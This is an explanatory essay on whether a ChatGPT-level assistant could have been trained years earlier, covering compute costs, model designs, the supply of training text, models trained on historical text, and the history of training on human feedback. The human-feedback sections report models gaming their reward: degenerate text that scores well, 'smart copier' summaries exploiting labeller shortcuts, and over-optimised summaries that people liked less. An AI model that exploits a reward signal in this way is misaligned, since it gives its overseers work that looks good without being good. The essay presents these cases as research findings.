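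At GPT-2's scale of 10²¹ FLOP, the fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need about 600 times as much computation as a 2017-style transformer. The same 25% changes give a range of roughly 100 to 4,000 times. Even a factor of 100 would turn Dynomight's estimate of 41 days on BlueGene/L into 11 years. A project in 2005 would therefore have needed to know about the transformer or something equally good.

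### Could recurrent networks have been enough?

Some researchers think older designs needed only small changes. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps a summary, called its state, of everything it has read so far. The new state depends on the old one in a complicated way, so the chip has to finish token 99 before it can start on token 100. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training passage at once.

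Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, removed this obstacle by simplifying the LSTM and a related design from 2014, the GRU. In the originals, small internal calculations called gates look at both the new token and the old state to decide what to keep. In the simplified versions they look only at the token. Each number in the state then follows the rule

vₜ = aₜ × vₜ₋₁ + bₜ,

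where aₜ and bₜ depend only on the token at position t. Two such steps in a row amount to one step of the same kind, so a chip can combine steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. It gets through 4,096 tokens in 12 rounds instead of 4,096 steps. Computer scientists have known this trick, the parallel scan, since the 1980s.

The simplified GRU trained 175 times faster than the ordinary one on passages of 512 tokens, and more than 1,300 times faster on passages of 4,096 tokens. Feng and colleagues wrote all the versions in plain code for this comparison, and the optimised LSTM software that people normally use would have been faster. Still, processing tokens one after another adds a delay beyond any difference in the number of operations, because the chip does no useful work while it waits for the previous token.

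The evidence on language is limited. Feng and colleagues trained their networks to predict the works of Shakespeare one character at a time. The simplified GRU reached a penalty of 1.548 after 575 training steps, and the transformer reached 1.547 after 2,000. Training on such a small collection can't show whether a network would learn facts, follow an argument or write code. Feng and colleagues say their chips limited them to small experiments, but they expect the result to hold at larger scales.

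Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, provide a much larger test. At Apple they trained versions of the LSTM and GRU with about 7 billion parameters. They kept the dependence on the old state and used Newton's method, which starts from a guess for all the states at once and corrects it a few times. Their LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16, against 9.55 for a transformer of similar size. (Perplexity is another way of expressing the prediction penalty, and lower is better.)

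This is a success for recurrent networks, but the network that achieved it differs greatly from the 1997 LSTM. Danieli and colleagues replaced the attention in a modern transformer with their LSTM and added parts from Mamba, a recent recurrent design. They also simplified the LSTM so that the numbers in its state no longer mix with one another directly. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M2RNN*, object that this simplification removes much of what such networks can compute. They find that ordinary LSTMs and GRUs still do much worse than transformers at language, mainly because their states are too small.

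A larger state appears to help a great deal. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, which stores its state as a table of numbers instead of the LSTM's list and trains in parallel. In 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, the xLSTM predicted text better for the same computation. Its developers ran the comparison, and they mostly used passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a lot of computation. But the experiments cover almost five orders of magnitude in computation, so the result isn't limited to tiny models.

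An assistant also has to retrieve details from earlier in the conversation, such as a name or a line of code. A transformer can look back at every token, whereas a recurrent network has only what it kept in its state. *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, 2025) identifies this kind of retrieval as the main bottleneck and proves that adding a single transformer layer is enough to remove it in theory.

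Attention is probably not the only way to build a capable language model, so builders with full hindsight would have a choice of designs. A team in 2012 with only the ordinary LSTM would have had to invent both a way to train it in parallel and a way to enlarge its state. Researchers published the first parallel versions in 2017 and 2018, at about the same time as the transformer, so capable language models might not have arrived much later without it.

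### GPT-2 for $73

The $73 model that beats GPT-2 comes from Karpathy's nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that trains a base model, teaches it to converse and provides a web page for talking to it. According to the note that Willison reproduces, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, at $8 per hour each. Karpathy's run in January 2026 took 3.04 hours on eight H100s, a recent Nvidia chip. By 4 March the record time was 2.02 hours, which would cost about $48 at the same hourly rate. The last improvement, down from 2.76 hours, came entirely from changing the training text.

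Estimating the number of operations in each run helps separate the effect of better methods from that of cheaper chips. Dynomight put GPT-2 at roughly 10²¹ FLOP. A calculation from the hardware gives a similar total. A TPU v3 peaks at 123 trillion operations per second, so 32 of them running for a week at 30% of peak would perform 7 × 10²⁰ operations. For nanochat, a copy of its documentation at Mintlify gives 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model of GPT-2's quality. Eight H100s would perform that many operations in 3.04 hours at a little under half their peak speed, which is plausible for well-written software.

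| | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $43,000 | $73 | 590 |
| Operations (FLOP) | 10²¹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 25 |
| Operations per dollar | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 24 |

On these figures, about half of the improvement (in multiplicative terms) comes from needing fewer operations and half from a lower price per operation. The split is rough because estimates of GPT-2's training compute range from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the number of operations could have fallen by a factor of between 5 and 60.

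Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides the 600-fold fall in a similar way. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 2.5 to software that uses the chips better, 5 to better learning methods and 8 to better text. The first two factors together make each operation 15 times cheaper, and the last two cut the number of operations by a factor of 40. Byrnes says he isn't an expert and offers the split only as a plausibility check.

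The 25-fold saving is much larger than the gain measured by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that modern transformers were only 1.33 times as efficient as those of 2017. Most of the difference is probably due to the training text. Gundlach and colleagues trained and tested every model on the same collection, so they couldn't measure a gain from cleaner text. Karpathy measures success by 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat's run in January used FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages that should prepare a model much better for such tests.

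Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this explanation directly. They took one published model recipe and one text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and gave the models ten fairly easy tests. The newest text alone gave a 12-fold gain, and the newest model recipe alone gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, much less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would predict. Starting from OpenAI's estimated 10²¹ FLOP, a 15-fold gain leaves a factor of only 1.7 to explain. Improvements made since 2025 and OpenAI's repeated passes over the same text, which teach a model less each time, could account for that. So could the uncertainty in GPT-2's figure.

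Millidge (2025) had argued this a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* accepts that better text may explain most of what researchers had measured as better algorithms. That would include part of the trend Ho and colleagues found, since their method couldn't distinguish better text from better algorithms.

Builders in an earlier year could copy a better learning method from a description, but they would have to produce the better text themselves. They could not have made FineWeb-Edu the same way, because its filter was trained on ratings that Llama 3, a language model from 2024, gave to sample pages.

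If they could somehow assemble text of that quality, training would take 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 300 hours on a single V100, and cost around $900 in 2018. At 30% of its benchmark speed, BlueGene/L could have done it in five and a half days in 2005. With text like GPT-2's and only the better model recipe, training would cost about $6,000 in 2018 and take five weeks on BlueGene/L, compared with four and a half months using OpenAI's original recipe.

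The result would be a poor assistant. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reported that the first version could hold a conversation after four hours of training, which cost about $100, and called an example "almost coherent". That version was slightly weaker than GPT-2, and overtaking GPT-2 took about 12 hours of training. The documentation says that a model of GPT-2's quality can write stories and poems and answer questions about the world, but compares it to a "kindergartener". Such a model is at best barely a basic assistant. It can reply in the right form, but a user couldn't rely on it for facts or working code.

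### The bill for GPT-3.5

The savings for GPT-2 don't carry over to a model more than a thousand times as expensive to train. Patel and Han suspect that clean text matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre pages too. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to read the same pages many times. And OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 with methods and text that were already better than those of 2019.

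The combined gain that Patel and Han measured averages a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 6 over the four years from early 2022. If GPT-3.5 was as badly balanced as GPT-3, correcting the balance would add a factor of 3. A mixture of experts, which divides the network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token, might add another factor of 2, according to the studies that Gundlach and colleagues reviewed. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of 36 for GPT-3.5, though the actual gain would probably be smaller because such gains tend to overlap.

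A sixfold gain would cut the cost of renting 2018 chips to train GPT-3.5 from $57 million to about $9 million, and a 36-fold gain would cut it to $1.6 million. Training on 1,024 V100s would take between three weeks and four months, depending on the gain. These figures all rely on Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-3.5. If that estimate is roughly right, a few people with full hindsight could have trained such a model in 2018 inside a company that owned the chips, or with several million dollars from investors, though one million would probably not have been enough.

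## Whether enough text existed

Builders in 2018 would also have needed a large amount of text. DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, and with the 6-fold to 36-fold savings estimated above, a GPT-3.5-level model needs 0.5 to 1.2 trillion tokens. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that Meta later trained its smaller models on a similar amount, 1 trillion tokens from a collection of about 1.4 trillion. OpenAI had used much less for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

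### The training text of GPT-2 and GPT-3

For GPT-2, OpenAI first tried Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that much of it was poor, and that another team had found many of its pages "mostly unintelligible". OpenAI turned to Reddit instead and followed 45 million links that each had at least three points from other users, then removed duplicates and all Wikipedia articles. This left about 8 million documents, containing 40 gigabytes of text. The newest links dated from December 2017, so this text was online more than a year before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

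GPT-3 needed far more than Reddit could supply, so OpenAI went back to Common Crawl and cleaned it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists five sources:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 410 billion | 60% |
| WebText2, a larger version of GPT-2's text | 19 billion | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% |
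| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

OpenAI gave extra weight to the sources it trusted most. GPT-3's training run of 300 billion tokens covered Wikipedia about three times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. OpenAI had filtered that text by keeping pages that resembled a set of good reference texts and removing near-duplicates. This reduced it from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, or 1.3% of the original.

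Most of this material existed by the end of 2018. WebText2 added Reddit links from January to October 2018, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The Common Crawl text came from 41 monthly collections between 2016 and 2019. At most 12 of those can date from 2019, so at least 29 existed by the end of 2018. If each month yielded about the same amount, those 29 held around 290 billion usable tokens, and GPT-3 used only about 180 billion from this source. Even the collections up to the end of 2017 would have supplied about 170 billion. OpenAI has not released its two collections of books, so it's hard to say when they became available, but they made up only 16% of the training.

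### Finding a trillion tokens in 2018

Little of this was ready to use. In 2018, a team could download Wikipedia, which had 3 billion tokens, and BookCorpus, which has just over 11,000 books according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). It could also download Common Crawl, but only in raw form. OpenAI did not release GPT-2's training text, and outsiders first recreated it in 2019. *The Pile*, a public collection of 800 gigabytes that mixes web pages with books and scientific papers, followed in 2021.

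*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google researchers cleaned a single Common Crawl snapshot, from April 2019, to make a collection called C4. The snapshot held 1.4 trillion tokens of English, of which 156 billion remained after cleaning. The researchers used crude rules. They dropped lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark, and pages that had fewer than five sentences, contained any word from a list of obscenities, or were not recognised as English by a small program. Running the published cleaning scripts costs thousands of dollars, a small fraction of the price of a training run. Meta's cleaning for LLaMA also used modest tools, including a simple classifier to detect the language and a model that estimates quality from short sequences of words. Builders with full hindsight could have written all of this cleaning software in 2018.

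Developers could also have filtered text less strictly than OpenAI, which kept an average of 10 billion tokens from each monthly Common Crawl collection. C4 has 156 billion tokens from a single collection. Seven collections filtered as C4 was would total more than a trillion tokens, although many pages would appear in more than one collection. OpenAI also left out everything Common Crawl had gathered before 2016.

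If that still fell short, the builders could have used the same text more than once. At the end of 2018, GPT-3's sources contained about 380 billion tokens, so training on a trillion would take between two and three passes, no more than Sber made for ruGPT-3.5. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trains small models on old Polish texts, a second pass brought about half as much improvement as moving to the next larger model.

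Someone could therefore have collected a trillion tokens of ordinary web text in 2018 with some months of work, but the text would not have been as good as FineWeb-Edu.

### Models that learned only from old text

Counting tokens doesn't show whether older text works as well for training a model as recent text does. Several groups have tested this by training models only on text written up to a chosen date.

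In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of chat models with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. They wanted to test share-price forecasts using models whose training data didn't include the outcomes. They trained the 1999 version only on text that existed by the end of that year, then made each later version by continuing the training on newer text.

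The researchers measured quality by giving the same requests to ChronoGPT-Instruct and to Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a modern chat model of similar size, and having an automatic judge choose the better answer. A model as good as Qwen would win half the time. The 1999 version of ChronoGPT-Instruct won 12.6% of the comparisons, the 2005 version 13.2%, the 2010 version 16.2% and the 2024 version 16.8%.

Even the 2024 version does badly, so the age of the text can't be the main reason for the low scores, which He and colleagues attribute to the small amount of text. Qwen was trained on 2.2 trillion tokens, about 31 times as many as the 70 billion behind ChronoGPT. For the 1999 version, the ratio is closer to 100. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the underlying base models, reports that the 1999 version was trained on three passes over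 7 billion tokens. Those tokens were the high-quality, openly available text reliably dated before 2000 that the researchers had collected, and much more text from that period existed.

The later versions had newer text and several times as much of it, yet they gained only four percentage points. This suggests that the date of the text matters much less than the quantity. But the evidence is weak, because every version loses the contest more than four times out of five, which makes it a poor way to tell them apart.

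The base models give a clearer result. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible of four endings to a short passage, the 1999 base model did better than a GPT-2 model of the same size. So twentieth-century text was enough to train a model that matches at least a small GPT-2.

ChronoGPT-Instruct still contains several anachronisms. He and colleagues selected its training text with the FineWeb-Edu filter, which depends on Llama 3. Most of the 425,000 sample conversations came from a 2024 collection, and GPT-3 had written another 67,000. They then used GPT-4.1 to remove every conversation that seemed to need knowledge from after 1999. Later facts don't appear to have reached the models. When asked to complete lists of American presidents, no version named the right person for an election after its cutoff.

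#### talkie

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with much older text. Its model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, all meant to date from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. By the rule of six, training took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would have cost around $450,000 on rented chips in 2018.

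They also trained a modern twin of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on recent web pages. The twin did better on average, but removing the many test questions about things nobody knew in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were about equally good at understanding language and handling numbers, but talkie was weaker on knowledge.

Levine and colleagues suspect that part of the remaining gap comes from bad scans. No one published digitally in 1930, so a machine had to turn images of printed pages into text, a process called optical character recognition (OCR). In their sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "emerald green" comes out as a jumble of letters and carets. They trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts and found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary OCR as from text typed by people. Simple automatic corrections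 raised this to about 70%. Newer OCR systems make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts, which defeats the purpose of the experiment.

They also estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, and that this should be enough for a model at the level of GPT-3.5. If they are right, enough text for ChatGPT existed before computers did. However, they call the estimate preliminary, and they are late with the next step toward testing it, a model at GPT-3's level that they hoped to release in the summer of 2026. In mid-September their website still described the model as a plan, and there has been no sign of it since.

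talkie isn't free of anachronisms either. The 13-billion-parameter model knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, because the filter that was supposed to catch later documents missed some. The chat version depends on modern models more directly. Its first examples came from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers during further training, and another Claude model held practice conversations with it. The average grade rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A builder in the past would have needed people for that work.

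#### TypewriterLM

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, with about two and a half passes over the data. They compared its base model with several others, including GPT-2 XL (the full-size GPT-2) and Qwen3-4B (a modern model). The tests were HellaSwag and ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, split into easy and hard parts. Guessing would score about 25%.

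| Base model | Newest training text | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2017 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

TypewriterLM nearly ties with GPT-2 XL on the hard science questions, but both models score barely above guessing. The result is too weak to support Luo and colleagues' view that it is a sign TypewriterLM can reason. On the other two tests TypewriterLM is clearly behind, although its training took about six times as much computation as GPT-2's. talkie is slightly ahead of GPT-2 XL, but its training took about 20 times as much computation. By this measure, training a model on old text is very inefficient.

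Part of the problem is that the tests use modern English. Luo and colleagues picked HellaSwag questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had a Claude model rewrite them in the prose of around 1800. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while GPT-2 XL's fell from 48.2% to 41.2%. So most of the difference between the two models on these questions came from unfamiliar style.

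For the chat versions of TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers built from the words of pre-1913 documents, though modern models helped write some of the questions and select the examples. A few later facts also got in, including the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, because the library catalogue had dated some journals by the year the series began, and volumes from decades later passed the filter.

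The scores in the table are for base models, so the modern chat examples and judges can't have raised them. Leaked facts from after the models' cutoffs could have raised them, but probably not by much. When Luo and colleagues asked about more than a thousand events after each model's cutoff, no version of either model showed real knowledge of more than 1% of them.

### Text that machines could read

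The more serious anachronism in talkie and TypewriterLM is that their old text comes from recent scans. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from digitised books in Harvard Library's collections. Google did not announce its plan to scan books from Harvard and other large libraries until December 2004, so almost all of those books were still only on paper in 2005. Scanning hundreds of thousands of volumes would have taken years, and the OCR of the time would have produced text that models learn poorly from.

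The web was a better source in 2005, at least for a search company. In 2006 Google published a list of common word sequences that it had counted in about a trillion words from public web pages. If cleaning had left 11% of that, as it did for C4, Google would have had around 110 billion words, several times as much as GPT-2 used. The web of 2006 may have been cleaner or dirtier than that of 2019, but this estimate leaves a wide margin. Anyone else would have had to collect the pages themselves, since Common Crawl did not exist yet. Even so, for a project on BlueGene/L, computing power would have been a tighter limit than text.

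It is less clear whether enough text existed in 2012. The 7-billion-parameter model that a government could have trained on Titan needs a trillion tokens. Common Crawl had been running for four years. Dodge and colleagues looked up when the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, first recorded a million of C4's pages, and found that 92% of the dates fell between 2011 and 2019. Taken at face value, this means that less than a tenth of C4, about 12 billion tokens, existed before 2011. That figure is probably too low as a measure of the text available then, because a crawl made in 2019 misses every page that had disappeared by that year, and the Internet Archive often finds pages late. A search company in 2012 probably had several hundred billion tokens of decent English, which might have been enough if the model trained on them a few times. A university group would have had much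 less, and would have had to clean it first.

By 2018 a shortage of text was no longer a serious obstacle in English. Other languages were worse off, and some still are. *Wieszcz-XIX* collects 6.7 billion tokens of Polish from before 1918, which is over a thousand times as much as the annotated collection for that period but only a fortieth of what talkie used. In nearly half of a hand-checked sample, OCR had lost the structure of the text entirely. Wilkowski (2026), in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, complains that there is still too little ready-made historical text to train very large models.

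### Code

A model can't properly learn to program from text written before 1931, however much of it there is. Levine and colleagues tested whether models like talkie could learn Python, a common programming language, from a few examples in the prompt. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a small share, and every correct program was either a single simple line or a slight change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) asked the chat version for a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, a code format for drawings. It replied that such a picture "was generated in 1860" and described how the pelican sat on the saddle. Even if training on a trillion old tokens did make a model as good as GPT-3.5 at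 conversation, the model would still lack the ability to program, which was one of the abilities that made ChatGPT useful.

Builders in 2018 had plenty of code. GitHub, where programmers share their projects, and Stack Overflow, where they answer each other's questions, had opened in 2008. Google had offered a public copy of much of GitHub's open-source code since 2016, so code was one of the few ingredients that were nearly ready to use. In 2012 both sites were only four years old. In 2005 a builder would have had to gather code from separate open-source projects, and explanations of it from mailing lists and Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web.

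None of the experiments with old text shows how well such a model would have written code. Songrun He and colleagues removed all code from the sample conversations for ChronoGPT-Instruct, and the other two models' training text ends long before the first programming language. The closest evidence is that OpenAI's models were already helping programmers in 2021, after training on code that was mostly no more than a few years old.

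## Teaching a model to follow instructions with the methods of the time

With enough chips, text and code, developers in 2018 could have trained a base model, but it would only have continued whatever a user typed. They would still have had to teach it to treat the user's words as a request.

### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

OpenAI's procedure starts with demonstrations. Hired workers, known as labellers, write good answers to a variety of requests, and the model trains on these by predicting the next token, as before. The technique was established by 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2015 paper that trained a language model on general text first and on labelled examples afterwards, and GPT-1 did the same with a transformer in 2018. But the labelled examples of the time mostly covered single tasks,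 such as translating a sentence or judging whether a review was favourable, so builders in 2019 would have had to commission answers to the mix of requests people make of an assistant.

Next, the model writes several answers to the same request, and a labeller ranks them. Ranking gives more consistent results than scoring each answer. Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers for scores from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed.

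The rankings then train an automatic judge, the reward model. This is a copy of the language model that gives a single score, r(x, y), to an answer y to the request x. For each pair of answers, training lowers the penalty

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where y₁ is the answer the labeller preferred and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the penalty is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores three points higher, it is only 0.05. OpenAI and DeepMind had trained game players this way in 2017, and the idea of learning a ranking from people's judgements is older still. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trace it to work on search results and cite an example from 1989. What researchers lacked in 2019 was experience in getting labellers to judge text by the standard they had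 in mind.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers a request, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's algorithm for this, proximal policy optimization (PPO), came from Schulman and colleagues in 2017. The danger is that the reward model is an imperfect judge, so the language model can learn to write strange text that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty and trained the model to maximise

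R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives the answer, ρ(y|x) is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer the original model would almost never have written needs a very high score to outweigh the penalty. In a test without the penalty, a model rewarded for cheerful prose wrote strings of words like "easily easily easily!" Another group had used such a penalty in 2017, with rewards based on music theory.

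All the algorithms were therefore public by the end of 2017, but nobody had yet shown that they worked together on a large pretrained language model.

### Human feedback on GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in September 2019, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest. They trained a separate model for each of four tasks. Two tasks were to continue a book excerpt, either in a positive and happy way or with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. For each task, labellers from Scale AI saw four possible texts and picked the best.

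On the style tasks, after training on 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Collecting 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement. People also chose the model trained on human preferences 77% of the time over one trained to score well with a program that recognises favourable reviews.

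For summaries, the team collected 60,000 comparisons per task and trained what it called "smart copiers". These models skipped greetings and other preamble, then copied whole sentences from the source. On news articles, 98% of their sentences were copies. Labellers preferred the models' summaries to those written by people, by 84% to 16% for news and 96% to 4% for Reddit posts. But they liked summaries made by copying the first three sentences of the source even better.

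This is partly because the researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model, 29 of the trained model's were accurate, compared with 6 of the original's. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labellers looked for copied text because that was quick. When choosing the best of four texts, labellers agreed with the researchers only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Two researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

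The team had trouble noticing such problems because it collected comparisons while the model was training. By the time it identified a careless labeller, some of that person's choices had already influenced the model. The most striking failure came from a programming error that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. As a result, the model was trained to produce the text that people liked least, while still writing fluent English. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only when training had finished.

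None of these models could have become a general assistant, however careful the labelling. Each learned one task from one kind of comparison, and a reward model trained to score how cheerful prose is doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. The style models added 24 tokens to a passage, and the summaries were at most 75 tokens long. Nobody trained the models on questions, letters or requests for code. The base model was also less than a two-hundredth of the size of GPT-3, and perhaps no amount of feedback could have made up for that.

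Ziegler and colleagues named dialogue as a particularly relevant application of the method, because it is hard to say what a conversation should achieve without asking the person taking part. They also knew of a dialogue system, published earlier in 2019, whose makers asked people what it should have said and trained it on their answers.

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues fixed most of the problems with summaries. They used models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and collected about 65,000 comparisons, sending them to labellers in large batches between training runs. They gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest ones. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time when choosing between two summaries, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. The smaller model's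 summaries beat the human-written ones 61% of the time, while those of a model ten times its size, trained only on written examples, did so 43% of the time.

Bigger base models probably contributed to this progress, and the team also made some changes to the algorithm. But much of it came from managing people better, which a team could have done in 2018 if it had known to. The experiment also confirmed the danger of trusting the reward model too far. Light training against it improved the summaries, but much more training made them worse, until people liked summaries less the higher they scored.

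### InstructGPT

OpenAI extended the method from single tasks to requests in general with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work in detail. The company hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, after testing their judgement. Training used about 13,000 demonstrations, as well as rankings of answers to 33,000 requests. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each request, which gave the reward model 6 to 36 pairs to learn from. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 requests, for which nobody had to write or rank an answer.

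GPT-3's customers rarely gave it instructions, because it didn't follow them reliably. OpenAI therefore asked the labellers to invent requests, partly based on the plans people described when applying for access. It used these requests to train a first version from demonstrations alone, which it released for testing in early 2021. Customers then began to send instructions, which supplied most of the requests for the later stages. A team in 2019 with no customers could have started the same way, but it would have had to release an early version and wait for people to use it.

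Existing academic data would have been a poor substitute for the data used to train InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of language tasks rewritten as instructions by other researchers. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. The academic collections leaned toward tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

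Raters preferred the finished InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples. One test asked for a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote a story. On tasks that called for using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

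In the best-known result, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This is strong evidence that training on human feedback makes a model more useful, but it doesn't show that the smaller model contained as much knowledge as GPT-3. It did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than an untuned model of the same size. Many of the test requests came from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results barely changed on requests written for GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences.

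### What the labelling would have cost in 2019

Training the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for demonstrations and 60 for reinforcement learning. (One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) Together, that is 1.8% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to train GPT-3. At 30% of peak speed and $3 per chip-hour, this extra training would have taken about 42,000 V100-hours and cost $125,000. The actual cost might have been several times higher, because generating answers during reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently.

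The labour was probably more expensive. This estimate counts the demonstrations and rankings OpenAI used for training and those it held back to check the models. The minutes per item and the rate of $20 an hour, including agency fees, are assumptions.

| Work | Items | Minutes each | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing demonstrations | 14,378 | 10 | 2,400 | $48,000 |
| Ranking four to nine answers | 51,094 | 15 | 12,800 | $255,000 |

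The total is about 15,000 hours, or nine to ten weeks of full-time work for 40 people. That seems plausible, given that Stiennon and colleagues needed "thousands of labeler hours" for 65,000 comparisons of short summaries. Ten minutes per demonstration may be too high, since half of the demonstrations that labellers wrote for their own requests were no longer than 18 tokens, and OpenAI built several examples from some of the instructions. But the table leaves out recruitment, training and the final evaluations. Allowing 50% more for these, and up to twice the hourly pay, gives a cost of roughly $300,000 to $900,000.

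Labelling prices in 2019 would have been similar, because the work depends on people rather than chips, and Scale AI was already doing it for Ziegler and colleagues. A laboratory spending $7 million to train GPT-3 could afford this. The cost matters more for the small team in Schulman's scenario. Better training recipes might have cut the cost of a GPT-3.5-level base model to between $1.6 million and $9 million on 2018 chips, but they would not have made people write or rank any faster. If the base model cost $1.6 million, labelling on this scale could have increased the bill by more than half.

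### Whether less would have been enough

OpenAI chose how much feedback to collect without knowing the minimum needed. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how far a team could get with very little. They trained Meta's largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, on just 1,000 requests and answers, with no ranking and no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites that already existed in 2018: the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, the instruction site wikiHow and a section of Reddit for short fiction. The researchers wrote most of the rest themselves.

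In 65% of comparisons on 300 test requests, people judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. The researchers checked 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found that 44 met the request's requirements.

LIMA needed a few more examples to handle conversation. None of the original 1,000 contained a dialogue, and in six of ten test conversations LIMA stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges. After the researchers added 30 dialogues, failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. A model can hardly learn conversation from scratch with 30 examples, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that LIMA learned nearly all its abilities in the first stage of training, and that tuning mostly teaches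 a model which style to use.

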